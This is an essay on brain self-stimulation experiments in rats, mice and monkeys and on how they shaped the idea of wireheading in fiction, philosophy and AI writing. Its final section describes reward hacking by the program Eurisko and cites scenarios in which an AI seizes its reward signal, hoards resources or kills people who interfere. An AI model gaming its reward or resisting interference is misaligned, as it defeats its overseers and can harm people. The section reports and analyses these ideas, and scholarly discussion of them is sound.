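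This idea had experimental support, since stimulating the bundle does make dopamine neurons fire. J. Moisan and Pierre-Paul Rompré recorded from dopamine neurons while stimulating rewarding sites towards the back of the midbrain, and found that current and pulse frequency traded off in much the same way whether they measured the firing of these neurons or the rats' lever pressing. Hernandez and colleagues extended this work and suggested that dopamine neurons add up the impulses from the fibres. If so, drugs that change the neurons' output would alter the size of the reward but not the number of pulses needed to reach half its maximum, which would produce the shift in price that the experiments found.

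Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues describe an experiment in which raising the pulse frequency above 250 a second continued to reduce the current that rats needed. But dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens rose little or not at all between 120 and 250 pulses a second, and at 1,000 it had generally fallen. If dopamine carried the whole signal, the current needed should have stopped falling once dopamine release stopped rising.

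Damage to the brain also had surprisingly little effect. Johnson and Stellar destroyed much of the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum on both sides of rats' brains, but stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus remained about as rewarding as before. Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély removed nearly all of the upper forebrain, including most of the regions that receive dopamine from the midbrain, but their rats still learned simple movements to turn on the current.

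None of these findings is decisive, because dopamine also reaches regions that survived the damage, and researchers measured its release in only one of its targets. Still, the findings gave some reason to doubt the series-circuit model before researchers could test it more directly by stimulating dopamine neurons alone.

### Value, pleasure and wanting

These measurements reveal more about what a self-stimulating rat is doing than a count of its lever presses does. The rat's brain reduces a burst of impulses to a single quantity, and the rat weighs that quantity against the time it takes to earn the burst and the other ways it could use that time. In the invented example, the rat spends as much time working for a reward of half the maximum strength that takes 5 seconds to earn as for the strongest reward when it takes 10. Real rats make similar trade-offs. Even when stimulation of the medial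 forebrain bundle is very strong, a rat typically spends half its time on something else if each burst takes about 12 seconds to earn, which is hard to reconcile with the image of an animal that cannot leave the lever.

This flexibility also counts against the simplest habit theory. Breton and his colleagues unpredictably changed the work required for stimulation and its pulse frequency from one trial to the next, and the rats adjusted once they had sampled the new conditions. A habit formed over thousands of earlier bursts should have kept them pressing regardless. A theory in which each burst updates the learned value of the lever could still explain the result, but only if the updating were very fast.

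Some rats on cocaine did behave as if the lever itself had become attractive. When each burst required little work, they spent much more time than usual working for pulses that were probably too weak to be rewarding. Hernandez and his colleagues suggest that the withdrawal of the lever, which had accompanied many strong bursts, had itself become rewarding and that cocaine enhanced this effect. Berridge's theory that dopamine makes reward cues more attractive predicts something similar, but a cue could also become pleasant through its association with a pleasant burst.

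The equations can't show whether the rat works for pleasure or because the stimulation makes it want more, because they have no term for feeling. R is the strength that a reward must have to explain how the rat spends its time. It would track the pleasure the rat has learned to expect in the first case and the strength of the wanting in the second, and the curve would have the same shape in both. The drug results don't help either, since a rat on pimozide would do about 20% less work for the stimulation whether the stimulation had become less pleasant, the rat wanted it less, or holding down the lever had come to seem harder.

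## What optogenetics showed about self-stimulation

An electrode in the medial forebrain bundle activates dopamine neurons mostly indirectly and excites many other cells, so it can't show what dopamine neurons do by themselves. Optogenetics, which makes chosen cells respond to light, let experimenters activate dopamine neurons alone. From 2011 onwards, they found that rats and mice would work for this stimulation. The finding seemed to fit the series-circuit hypothesis, in which dopamine neurons pass on the electrode's signal, but a drug experiment published in 2020 gave a strong reason to doubt that hypothesis.

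### Making one kind of cell respond to light

The technique relies on channelrhodopsin-2, a protein from a green alga that forms a channel in a cell's outer membrane. Blue light opens the channel, charged particles flow in, and the neuron fires.

The difficult part is getting the channel into dopamine neurons only. As *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains, researchers use rats or mice that make an enzyme, Cre, only in cells that also make tyrosine hydroxylase, which a cell needs to produce dopamine. They inject the midbrain with a virus carrying the gene for the channel in a form that works only in cells with Cre. The virus enters many kinds of cell, but only the dopamine neurons build the channel. An optical fibre just above them delivers the light, usually in pulses of 5 or 10 milliseconds.

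In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, Stauffer, Lak and colleagues (2016) adapted the method for ordinary monkeys by using a second virus to deliver Cre. Of the 1,214 dopamine neurons they counted under the microscope, 451 had the channel. All but 21 of the 472 cells with the channel appeared to be dopamine neurons.

### Animals that work for light

In 2011 Ilana Witten and colleagues gave rats two identical ports to poke with their noses, only one of which activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. The rats strongly preferred the active port, according to *Light Up the Brain*, a review of optogenetics. Rodents in other experiments have poked thousands of times in a session for similar stimulation.

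Antoine Adamantidis and colleagues found a weaker effect in mice the same year. According to Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, the light revived poking that the mice had learned and then given up, but it wasn't enough by itself. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012) had more success with mice in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*. Dopamine neurons fire faster for only about 200 milliseconds after an unexpectedly good natural reward, and they found that a light pulse imitating this brief response could reinforce an action.

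Rossi and colleagues worked on the substantia nigra, the neighbouring region whose dopamine neurons die in Parkinson's disease. Eight mice had the channel, and four control mice had only a fluorescent protein. Pressing one lever delivered five seconds of light at 50 pulses a second. The mice were not hungry and had no previous training, but all eight with the channel came to prefer that lever, while the controls rarely pressed it. The experimenters also tested whether the mice would tire of the light, which they called "satiety", by giving them a second hour with the lever straight after the first. The mice pressed just as much.

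The mice responded quickly to changes in what the lever did. They switched levers when the experimenters swapped them, and they stopped pressing almost at once when the light stopped. When each burst took three or five presses instead of one, they pressed more and earned about the same number of bursts. In another test, a burst came every ten seconds as long as the mouse left the lever alone, and each press delayed the next burst. All four mice in this test pressed less over three sessions. A learned value that updates quickly could explain this change, whereas a rigid habit would have kept them pressing.

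Pressing fell more slowly in that test than when the light stopped altogether. Rossi and colleagues had no convincing explanation for this difference. Priming may account for it, since the mice that had to avoid the lever were still getting free bursts.

Rossi and colleagues also let four mice keep the light on for as long as they held the lever down. They reasoned that a mouse that felt immediate pleasure would learn to hold the lever longer. Instead, the presses became shorter over six sessions. The researchers concluded that the stimulation wasn't immediately pleasant, but said that it might produce delayed pleasure or that the mice might enjoy the moment it stopped.

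The short presses are weak evidence against pleasure. The mice had already had many sessions in which a quick press was enough. Holding on may have brought little extra benefit, because recordings from live animals show that dopamine neurons increasingly fail to fire in response to the later pulses in a fast train. Rats working for electrical stimulation also cut strong bursts short, so a short press doesn't show that the stimulation is worthless to the animal.

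### What cues add

In many of these experiments, a light in the port or a tone accompanied the stimulation, so the animals might have been working partly for the cue. Wolff and Saunders (2024), in *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, gave rats a one-second burst of stimulation either with or without a cue. Over ten one-hour sessions, the rats without a cue poked more than control rats whose neurons did not respond to light. The rats with a cue poked much more than either of the other groups, and they were already ahead in the first ten minutes of the first session. They also kept poking during the burst itself, when extra pokes earned nothing.

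The cue was not rewarding by itself, since the control rats received it too and rarely poked. It may have become attractive through its link with dopamine, as Berridge's theory would predict. It could also have helped the rats learn by marking exactly when a poke succeeded, which would explain why the difference appeared so early.

Mice can also learn from stimulation without a cue. In *Dopamine builds and reveals reward-associated latent behavioral attractors* (2024), mice in a circular arena received half a second of stimulation when they entered any of three places, but never twice in a row at the same one. They learned to run between the places, taking shorter routes and running faster over time. Each approach to a place required different movements, so the stimulation can't simply have strengthened one fixed response.

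### Value and wanting

Stauffer and colleagues tested whether the stimulation adds to the value of a natural reward. They showed two monkeys a pair of unfamiliar pictures. Choosing one picture brought juice, and choosing the other brought the same juice along with light to the dopamine neurons. The monkeys chose at random at first, but after about ten trials they preferred the picture that came with light. The same preference developed repeatedly with new pairs of pictures. Light shone into the other side of the brain, where the neurons had no light-sensitive channel, produced no preference, which rules out heat from the light as the cause.

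In one monkey, dopamine neurons also began to respond more strongly to the picture that predicted juice and light than to the one that predicted juice alone. Temporal-difference learning predicts this, because a larger reward gives its cue a higher value. The experiment shows that stimulating dopamine neurons can raise the value of an option, but not whether the monkeys chose it because it was more pleasant or because they wanted it more.

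In *Optogenetic self-stimulation in the nucleus accumbens*, Cole, Robinson and Berridge (2018) stimulated cells that receive dopamine, rather than the neurons that release it. Many cells in the accumbens carry one of two types of dopamine receptor, D1 or D2. Mice could touch a metal spout to activate one type of cell for one second at a time, while another spout did nothing. Mice with light-sensitive D1 cells touched the working spout more than 500 times per half-hour session on average. Mice with light-sensitive D2 cells earned dozens to hundreds of bursts of stimulation, and control mice touched the spout about ten times.

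In a second test, the mice could turn on the light by entering one corner of a box and moving around there. The D1 mice sought out this corner, but the D2 mice did not, and a few of them gradually came to avoid it. Activating D2 cells therefore seems to be weakly rewarding in some conditions and possibly unpleasant in others.

Cole and colleagues interpret the D1 result as strong "wanting". In the spout test, they moved the spouts every three days to distinguish motivation from habit. The D1 mice's high average across all nine days suggests that they followed the working spout to its new positions. But the researchers did not measure enjoyment separately, such as through the facial reactions Berridge had used with sugar, so the mice might also have liked the stimulation.

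*Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*, published in November 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated or silenced dopamine neurons in mice for a second or two at the start of some trials. The conclusion in its title counts against the idea that each brief burst of dopamine immediately energizes whatever the animal is doing. One might expect such an effect if dopamine directly creates "wanting". But dopamine could still affect which action the animal starts, which is closer to what Berridge means by "wanting".

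### What a burst of dopamine teaches

Light also allowed a cleaner test of the teaching theory than cocaine or nicotine had. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used blocking, in which rats learn little about a new cue if an old one already predicts the reward. According to *Reward prediction error in learning-related behaviors*, the rats did learn about the new cue when the experimenters activated dopamine neurons with light. Redish's model predicts this effect, but the result doesn't show that learned values grow without limit.

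It is less clear what the rats learn. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which rats learned which event followed each cue, even when that event was worth nothing to them. Cues followed by stimulation did not gain value of their own, contrary to the standard theory, in which a burst of dopamine makes the preceding cue more valuable.

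Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) found something similar in a blocking experiment with nine rats, reported in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation*. Stimulation at 20 pulses a second made the rats learn that a new sound predicted food. The researchers then paired that food with nausea for some of the rats. When these rats heard the sound again, they spent less time at the food port than rats that still valued the food. The stimulation had therefore taught them to expect that particular food, not just that the sound was good.

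In their main experiment, Millard and colleagues tested whether rats think of stimulation as a particular reward, as they do with food. The rats learned that one sound predicted sugar pellets and another predicted a one-second burst of light. Separately, they learned that one lever delivered pellets and another delivered the light. Six rats received light at 20 pulses a second and five at 50. The experimenters gradually raised the number of presses required for each reward from one to an average of ten.

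All the rats kept working for pellets as the effort required increased. The rats receiving 50 pulses a second worked about as hard for light as for pellets, but those receiving 20 pulses a second largely stopped working for it.

In the final test, the experimenters played the sounds while neither lever delivered anything. The sound paired with pellets made the rats press the pellet lever. The sound paired with light made rats press the light lever if they had been stimulated at 50 pulses a second, but not at 20. The rats had never heard that sound while learning to use the levers, so only the stimulation that both had produced linked it to the light lever. The rats stimulated at 50 pulses a second must therefore have learned to expect that specific reward.

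This is some of the best evidence that self-stimulation isn't just a habit. A rat that had learned only that pressing is good would have no reason to choose the light lever when it heard the sound associated with light. But a devaluation test would still be needed to show whether the rat would stop pressing if the stimulation lost its value.

In recordings from seven dopamine neurons, the faster and slower trains produced about the same total number of impulses, because the neurons failed to fire on more of the later pulses in the faster train. The faster train therefore didn't work better by producing more impulses, but its first ten impulses came in a shorter time. It also caused more dopamine release in the accumbens of three rats, with a peak about as high as the one a food pellet produced. The slower train caused less release than food did.

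Dopamine neurons typically fire 10 to 20 times a second during a natural prediction error. Millard and colleagues therefore argue that the natural signal drives learning without being a reward, and that stimulation at 50 pulses a second creates an artificial event that rats treat as a reward in itself. If so, experiments with fast stimulation reveal little about what prediction errors normally do.

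The distinction may be less sharp. Millard's rats poked many times for the slower stimulation when every poke earned it, and Wolff and Saunders's rats worked for it without a cue. The slower stimulation could simply be too small a reward to be worth ten presses. Comparing it with a food reward of similarly low value would help settle this. Stauffer and colleagues used faster trains too, which might explain why their monkeys came to value the picture that predicted light.

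### When natural rewards do more than dopamine

*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) showed that stimulation can fail to replace a natural reward even when it reliably activates dopamine neurons. Mice chose left or right, and each choice opened one of two reward ports, one above the other. One choice usually opened the upper port and the other the lower one, but one time in five the result was reversed. For long periods, one port gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and then the odds changed.

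Suppose a mouse goes left, unexpectedly gets the upper port, and finds a reward there. A mouse that repeats whatever preceded a reward will go left again, but one that has learned how the task works will go right, because going right usually opens the upper port. The mice tended to switch in this way. Their dopamine activity also reflected an understanding of the task. A reward at one port reduced the dopamine response to the other port on the next trial, as if the mice knew that when one port is good, the other is bad.

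The experimenters then activated or silenced dopamine neurons at the moment the mice learned whether they would get a reward. Neither affected later choices, although the mice would work for the same stimulation in a self-stimulation test. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues suggest that the highly trained mice used rewards as information about which port was currently good, which a burst of dopamine doesn't provide. The researchers built a neural network that behaved the same way. One part worked out the state of the task, and another used prediction errors to learn more slowly what to do in each state.

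In a simpler task, dopamine did affect later choices. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* (2020) describes mice that made decisions about visual stimuli. Their learning depended on dopamine activity when they received the outcome, but not when they saw the stimulus. Whether artificial dopamine changes behaviour therefore seems to depend on how the animal solves the problem. Stimulation may control a rat's behaviour so well in a box with one working lever because the rat has little to work out.

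### The same drug with light and with electricity

Under the series-circuit hypothesis, electrical reward depends on dopamine neurons. If this is correct, a drug that strengthens dopamine signals should affect electrical reward and reward from light in the same way. Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues tested this by repeating the reward-mountain experiment with light.

Seven rats held down a lever to earn one-second bursts of light pulses that activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. The experimenters varied the pulse frequency and how many seconds the rats had to hold the lever for each burst. They tested each rat in ten sessions after an injection of GBR12909, which slows the removal of dopamine, and in ten sessions after an inactive injection.

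Without the drug, the rats weighed strength against price much as rats working for electricity do. The drug had a different effect:

| | Electricity to the medial forebrain bundle | Light to dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse frequency needed on the drug | No reliable change in any rat | 25–69% lower in six rats, 22% higher in one |
| Price rats would pay on the drug | Higher in most rats | Higher in all seven, by up to about double |
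| Variation in price between rats, without the drug | About twofold | More than tenfold |

The rats varied widely in how much work they would do for the light, which suggests that it was far more rewarding for some than for others. One rat would spend half its time working for the strongest light even when each one-second burst took more than 50 seconds to earn. Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues suggest that the optical fibres reached different groups of dopamine neurons in different rats, and that stimulating these groups may be rewarding for different reasons. In *Optical Intracranial Self-Stimulation (oICSS)*, Song, Soler-Cedeño and Xi (2024) cite evidence that dopamine neurons projecting to the core of the nucleus accumbens support self-stimulation, while some of those projecting to its outer shell do not.

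The main problem for the series circuit is that GBR12909 lowered the pulse frequency rats needed when the stimulation was light, but not when it was electricity. The drug increases the surge of dopamine that each burst of stimulation produces, so a rat needs fewer pulses to get the same surge. This can lower the required frequency only if the step that converts firing into reward comes after the dopamine neurons. If an electrode worked by exciting those same neurons, its signal would also go through that step, and the drug should have lowered the frequency for electricity too.

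The separate changes in frequency and price also show that reward levels off as dopamine increases. A stronger dopamine signal can produce its own shift in frequency only if reward has a ceiling. If reward instead rose with the square of the dopamine signal, without limit, doubling the signal would make every reward four times as large, whatever the pulse frequency. Rats would accept a higher price, but the effect would look the same as that of a drug that multiplied all rewards by four.

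The increase in the amount of work the animals would do for stimulation needs another explanation, perhaps that GBR12909 also raises the background level of dopamine between bursts. As with electrical stimulation, the experiment can't show whether this makes the reward larger or the work seem easier.

One possible defence of the series circuit is that GBR12909 affects the two kinds of stimulation differently. Dopamine neurons have receptors that reduce their activity when dopamine builds up around their cell bodies, so the drug might make them less responsive to signals from the fibres the electrode stimulates. Light would bypass this effect because it acts on the neurons directly. But the reduced responsiveness would have to cancel out the larger dopamine surge almost exactly in every rat. The protein that GBR12909 blocks is also much scarcer around the cell bodies than at the ends of the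 axons, and in slices of guinea-pig brain the drug did not increase dopamine release near the cell bodies.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The electrical bursts lasted half a second and the light bursts a full second, and the two experiments used different rats. All the measurements come from one research group. A stronger test would use bursts of the same length for both kinds of stimulation.

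### The convergence model

Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues proposed the convergence model to replace the series circuit. In this model, the myelinated fibres stimulated by the electrode and the dopamine neurons carry separate reward signals. Each signal rises with the firing rate of its own neurons and then levels off. The brain then adds the two signals, and the total determines how much the animal works. Light produces reward only through the dopamine neurons, whereas an electrode can produce it without them.

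Current in the bundle also makes dopamine neurons fire, and the model has to account for this. The drug should strengthen that part of the reward, so it might be expected to lower the pulse frequency rats need. Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues used a computer simulation to show why it might not. With a moderate signal from the electrode, the dopamine route adds only a small reward, and only at higher frequencies than the main route needs. The drug shifts the dopamine curve to lower frequencies, but not below those the main route needs, so the total reward still starts to rise at about the same frequency.

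When the researchers simulated a much stronger signal to the dopamine neurons, the dopamine curve did rise above the main route's curve, and the required frequency fell somewhat. This could explain why a few rats in earlier studies needed a different frequency when given cocaine or another drug that affects dopamine. The model also predicts that such changes will be more common with longer electrical bursts and higher drug doses, a prediction experimenters can test.

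It also explains the older finding that raising the pulse frequency kept making electrical stimulation more rewarding after dopamine release had levelled off. And it avoids an odd feature of the series circuit, in which fast, resource-intensive myelinated fibres would send all their information through slower dopamine neurons.

But the simulation shows only that the model can produce the observed results, not that the brain works this way. The researchers had to take some of the model's values from electrical experiments because nobody had measured them with light. No one has identified the myelinated fibres that the second route requires, either. The evidence against the simple series circuit is therefore stronger than the evidence for this replacement.

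Optogenetic work on other cells also suggests that reward can begin in many places. Song and colleagues list experiments in which rodents worked to activate cells that release glutamate or serotonin. Some of these cells may act by exciting dopamine neurons, though, so the list doesn't prove there are independent routes to reward.

The model could also matter for treating depression. Pallikaras and Shizgal point out that stimulant drugs, which increase dopamine signalling, have not reliably treated depression when used alone. They suggest that if stimulating the medial forebrain bundle does help patients, fibres that don't release dopamine may be partly or wholly responsible.

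### Unnatural firing and stimulation that animals notice

Light can target one type of cell, but it doesn't reproduce the way those cells normally fire. Each pulse makes many neurons fire almost together, whether or not they would normally respond to the same event. In the monkey recordings that established the prediction-error theory, 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons showed the expected pattern, according to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, a 2026 review, but light can also activate the rest. The timing is often unnatural too. Rossi's five-second bursts lasted about 25 times as long as the natural response that Kim and colleagues imitated. To reduce this problem, Cole and colleagues used weak, continuous light, which may let cells keep more of their own rhythm.

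Animals can also notice the stimulation itself. Luis-Islas, Luna and colleagues (2022), in *Optoception*, used light to stimulate one of several brain areas as thirsty mice crossed between two drinking spouts. The stimulation, at first paired with a tone, meant that the mouse should turn back to the spout it had just left. If it carried on, it got a puff of air instead of sugar water. The mice learned to use this signal whichever area the experimenters stimulated, and whether or not the stimulation was rewarding. They could also learn to go to one port after 10 pulses a second and to another after 20.

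The sensation seems to depend on which part of the brain is stimulated. Mice that had learned to respond to stimulation of the accumbens did not necessarily respond to stimulation of the cerebellum until they had learned that signal too. The researchers don't know what the mice sense. It could be something like a touch or a sound, a change in the body, or the beginning of a movement.

Mice can notice stimulation without finding it rewarding, so noticing it doesn't explain why an animal works for it. Noticeable stimulation is a greater problem for experiments on learning. In a blocking experiment, if rats can feel the stimulation, the outcome differs from before, and that difference alone might lead them to pay attention to the new cue. To rule this out, an experimenter could replace the dopamine burst with equally noticeable stimulation of cells not involved in reward.

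## How the experiments became the idea of wireheading

While researchers argued about what electrical stimulation does to a rat, science fiction writers assumed that it gives pleasure and imagined people using it at home. Philosophers used the example of brain stimulation to test the view that pleasure is the only thing worth having. By 2001, writers on AI had applied the idea to machines that might take control of their own reward signals. Retellings of the rat experiments became simpler over time, and the rats died in more of them.

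### Current addicts in fiction

*Golden the Ship Was—Oh! Oh! Oh!* (Smith, 1959), a magazine story that Paul Linebarger wrote under the pen name Cordwainer Smith, contains an early version of the idea. Its hero, Lord Admiral Tedesco, lies on a cushion of air with his "brain pleasure centers plugged into the triggering current". He has been there for 20 hours, although the rules allow only six, and has forgotten his food, women, clothes and books. When he learns from a message that Earth is in danger, he presses a button to stop the current and leaves to command a giant decoy ship. After the victory he reaches for the button again, but finds that thinking about what he has done pleases him more than the current does.

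Smith changed the experiment so that the current flows until Tedesco turns it off, whereas Olds's rats had to keep pressing a lever for short bursts. Wanting or habit could explain why a rat kept pressing, but Tedesco doesn't have to press anything to keep the current on, so pleasure is the natural explanation for why he stays.

The best-known version is Larry Niven's novella "Death by Ecstasy", a murder mystery set in 2123, which *Galaxy* magazine published in January 1969 as "The Organleggers". In the opening pages, reproduced in AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy*, police call the detective Gil Hamilton to an apartment to identify an old friend, Owen Jennison, who sits dead and grinning in an armchair with a month's growth of beard. A small black cylinder sticks out of the top of his head, connected by a cord to a wall socket. Niven calls the cylinder a droud, "a current addict's transformer".

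According to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), Jennison starved to death over several weeks, smiling the whole time. People in Niven's future have little sympathy for current addicts, because anyone who gets a droud knows it will lead to addiction. But Hamilton can't believe his friend chose to die this way, and it turns out that somebody wanted Jennison dead. His starvation, like that of the rats that could eat for only an hour a day, therefore depended partly on someone else's arrangements.

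Niven returned to the subject in other stories set in Known Space, his imagined future. *Ringworld* (1970) features the tasp, a device that stimulates a person's pleasure centre from a distance, without an implant. In *The Ringworld Engineers* (1980), the hero, Louis Wu, is addicted to electrical brain stimulation but manages to quit, which almost nobody else in the series does. The addiction kills so many people that it acts as natural selection against those without self-control. Niven explains the idea with an experiment in which rats pressed a lever and ignored food until they died.

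Michael Crichton's *The Terminal Man* (1972) is closer to the habit theory. Surgeons implant 40 electrodes in Harry Benson's brain to control his seizures, but the current also stimulates his pleasure centre. He begins to have more seizures because each one brings more stimulation. The seizures need not be deliberate, since the current could strengthen whatever his brain did just before it arrived.

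In Spider Robinson's *Mindkiller* (1982), wireheading is a method of suicide. According to Wikipedia, a main character, Karen Scholz, has tried to kill herself by leaving the current on permanently, which overrides her desire for food. Robinson set the novel in the near future of the late 1980s and used the electrode to introduce a wider range of technologies for controlling the brain.

### Where the word came from

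The word "wirehead" may not appear in Niven's 1969 novella, though he is often credited with coining it there. In *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, one reader looked through a copy and found only "current addiction", but found "wirehead" in "The Defenseless Dead", another Gil Hamilton story, published in 1973. Someone else dated Niven's first use to *The Ringworld Engineers* and said that William Burroughs had already used the word in *Naked Lunch* in 1959.

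The evidence for Burroughs is weak because nobody quoted the passage or gave a page number. The 1973 date has better support because that reader had the text at hand, and Niven does write "current addict" rather than "wirehead" when he introduces the droud. But the reader only browsed the novella and could have missed the word. The earliest reasonably well-supported date is therefore 1973, though a full search of the earlier texts could change it.

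The word "wirehead" later took on other meanings. Bruce Sterling used it in his Shaper/Mechanist stories of the 1980s for people who can link their minds to computers. *Wirehead* (1995), an entry in the online computing dictionary FOLDOC, defines a wirehead as a hardware hacker or an expert in local networks. It adds that the term probably came from science fiction slang for a brain-stimulation addict.

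These dates show that the term was in use before 2008, when some accounts say the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro coined it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, also applied it to AI before Omohundro did, using "wireheading" in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) for a possible failure of self-modifying AI.

### Smart's electrodes and Nozick's machine

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart used Olds and Milner's work to test his own moral theory. Smart was a utilitarian, so he judged actions by their consequences. Hedonistic utilitarians also believe that only pleasure is good in itself. In his essay for *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a revision of work he had published in 1961, Smart imagined a bald man with several electrodes sticking out of his skull. Separate electrodes give him the pleasures of eating, drinking and sex. Automatic factories do most of the work,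 so he can spend hours every day stimulating himself. If pleasure is all that matters, it is hard to say why we shouldn't aim for a world full of such people.

Smart disliked this prospect and tried to work out why. One possible reason is that the pleasures of learning or making something often lead to further pleasures, for other people as well, whereas the pleasure of an electrode leads to none. A hedonist can accept this reason, but it loses its force if the electrode gives enough pleasure by itself and machines provide everything else.

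Smart also thought that when we call people happy, we partly express approval of their condition and a willingness to share it. We might therefore agree that the man at the switch is contented and enjoying himself, but refuse to call him happy. This explains why people disagree about the case, but it doesn't show who is right, because someone who found the electrodes attractive could call the man happy with equal justification.

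The example troubles hedonists only if the current is pleasant. If it just made the man want more, a hedonist could reject his life as easily as anyone else. But Smart's argument doesn't depend on what rats feel, since he could ask what we should think if a pleasant electrode existed. The experiments made that question seem less far-fetched.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), also involves electrodes but raises a different question. Customers choose their experiences in advance, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, then float in a tank while scientists stimulate their brains to produce them. Once inside, customers believe that everything is really happening. Nozick thought we would have good reasons not to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it, and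 we want contact with a reality that people haven't made.

Smart's man has pleasure but little else in his life, so we might object that his existence is monotonous. Nozick's customer can experience all the variety of a good life, including love, work and success after a struggle, but none of it is real. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter, but that they should be rich and varied, could reject Smart's electrodes and still accept Nozick's machine. Nozick's argument also doesn't depend on the rat experiments, because his machine can, by definition, produce any experience.

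Smith's story comes close to Nozick's point, because Tedesco turns away from the current after he has really accomplished something. But he does so because the accomplishment gives him more pleasure, which a hedonist would accept. The story would challenge hedonism more if Tedesco knew that the current was more pleasant and still preferred to defend Earth.

### Pearce and the end of suffering

The British philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, thought the experiments suggested that lasting happiness is possible. In his HedWeb essay *Wirehead Hedonism*, first published in 1999, he argued that people tire of food, drink and sex but that stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres "never palls". If so, constant pleasure need not lead to boredom. The evidence from rats is mixed, though, since those with septal electrodes slowed down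 during long sessions. Pearce thought that evolution keeps us discontented because restless animals left more offspring, and that feedback mechanisms in the brain pull our mood back towards a set point.

Although Pearce was interested in electrodes, he called both them and drugs "dirty and inelegant stopgaps". He would prefer genetic changes that raise the set point for happiness from birth. People would still feel better at some times than at others, but within a much happier range. This variation matters because feelings carry information, such as which actions have gone well. Constant stimulation at full strength would remove that information, but a person whose mood varied between good and wonderful could still learn from experience.

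Pearce also thought that greater happiness needn't make people passive or selfish. He pointed out that dopamine-increasing drugs tend to make animals explore more and find more things rewarding, and that drugs such as MDMA can increase empathy. In his view, the image of a frantic rat keeps people from taking such possibilities seriously. He compared this image to soma, the drug in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* that keeps citizens content with empty lives, because both make a world without suffering look degrading.

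*Wirehead Hedonism* (Pearce, 2026), a revised version of the essay, uses Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking to reject the rat as a model of happiness. Pearce now describes the rat as "urgently miserable", driven by a desire it can't satisfy. He argues that efforts to improve human mood should act on the brain's systems for liking, such as opioid receptors in the ventral pallidum.

This answers the objection that a happier humanity would resemble a colony of self-stimulating rats. But it also undermines the evidence for his earlier claim, because if the rats weren't enjoying the current, their tireless pressing doesn't show that pleasure never wears off. Berridge's experiments also don't support the word "miserable", since they don't show that a rat suffers when it wants more current.

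Pearce also takes up a newer objection, drawn from AI. Critics might say that genetically happier people would have the feelings that go with a good life but not the life itself, like a program that gets high scores without doing its task. Pearce replies that designers give an AI its reward signal from outside, as an imperfect substitute for what they want, whereas happiness isn't a substitute for anything else. This reply would satisfy a hedonist but not someone persuaded by Nozick.

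### From rats to machines

A computer program had shown similar behaviour well before AI researchers borrowed the word. Yampolskiy's 2014 survey of the problem, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, describes two cases from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko could change its own rules and goals to make discoveries. In one case, Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had changed its rules so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid every error by doing nothing.

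In the other case, Eurisko kept track of which rules had contributed to good results. One rule did nothing except find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules credited with proposing them. It earned a very high rating because it seemed partly responsible for everything that went well. Lenat dealt with such problems by moving the code that judged success to a place where Eurisko couldn't change it.

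The second case is closer to self-stimulation because the rule got credit without doing any useful work. Omohundro discussed it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) as an example of what he called counterfeit utility. Utility measures how well a system is meeting its goals, and a system counterfeits it by raising the measure without achieving the goals.

Omohundro saw wireheading as a weakness that he expected advanced systems to try to guard against. He imagined a chess program whose goal is to win as many games as possible. The program keeps its number of wins in memory and could increase that number directly, but doing so wouldn't win any games, so it would have no reason to.

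In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter what it observes. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns to get as much reward as possible, receives its reward as part of those observations, so it will use the box to give itself high reward whatever is happening in the world. Their argument follows from how they define the agent. Its only link to the rat experiments is the general idea of getting a reward without doing what normally earns it.

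Bill Hibbard drew more on human behavior than on the rat experiments. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), he noted that humans often avoid deluding themselves even when they could. He proposed that an agent should use its observations to build a model of the world and judge its success by the state of that model. An agent that understood the delusion box would then know that false observations hadn't improved anything. Hibbard developed this approach further in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

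Yampolskiy traces the term to Olds and Milner's experiments and extends it to drugs, counterfeit money, cheating in exams, fake product reviews and sex with contraception. In each case, he argues, people get a reward directly instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The comparison is loose, because a counterfeiter has to deceive other people and then spend the money, while the electric current acts directly on the rat's brain.

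Yampolskiy thought that wireheading in machines could have much worse consequences than idleness. A system might convert more and more matter into computer memory to store a larger reward number, or kill people to stop them from interfering with its reward. He considered the problem unsolved for sufficiently capable self-improving systems, although many others expected such systems to choose not to wirehead.

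The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the idea in two ways in *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine told to make people happy might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains, like Niven's drouds. A machine designed to maximize its own reward might seize control of the reward signal, then keep acquiring resources to protect it. The starving rat is a poor model for this danger. It harms only itself because it ignores everything except the lever, whereas Bostrom's machine would closely monitor anything that might cut off its reward.

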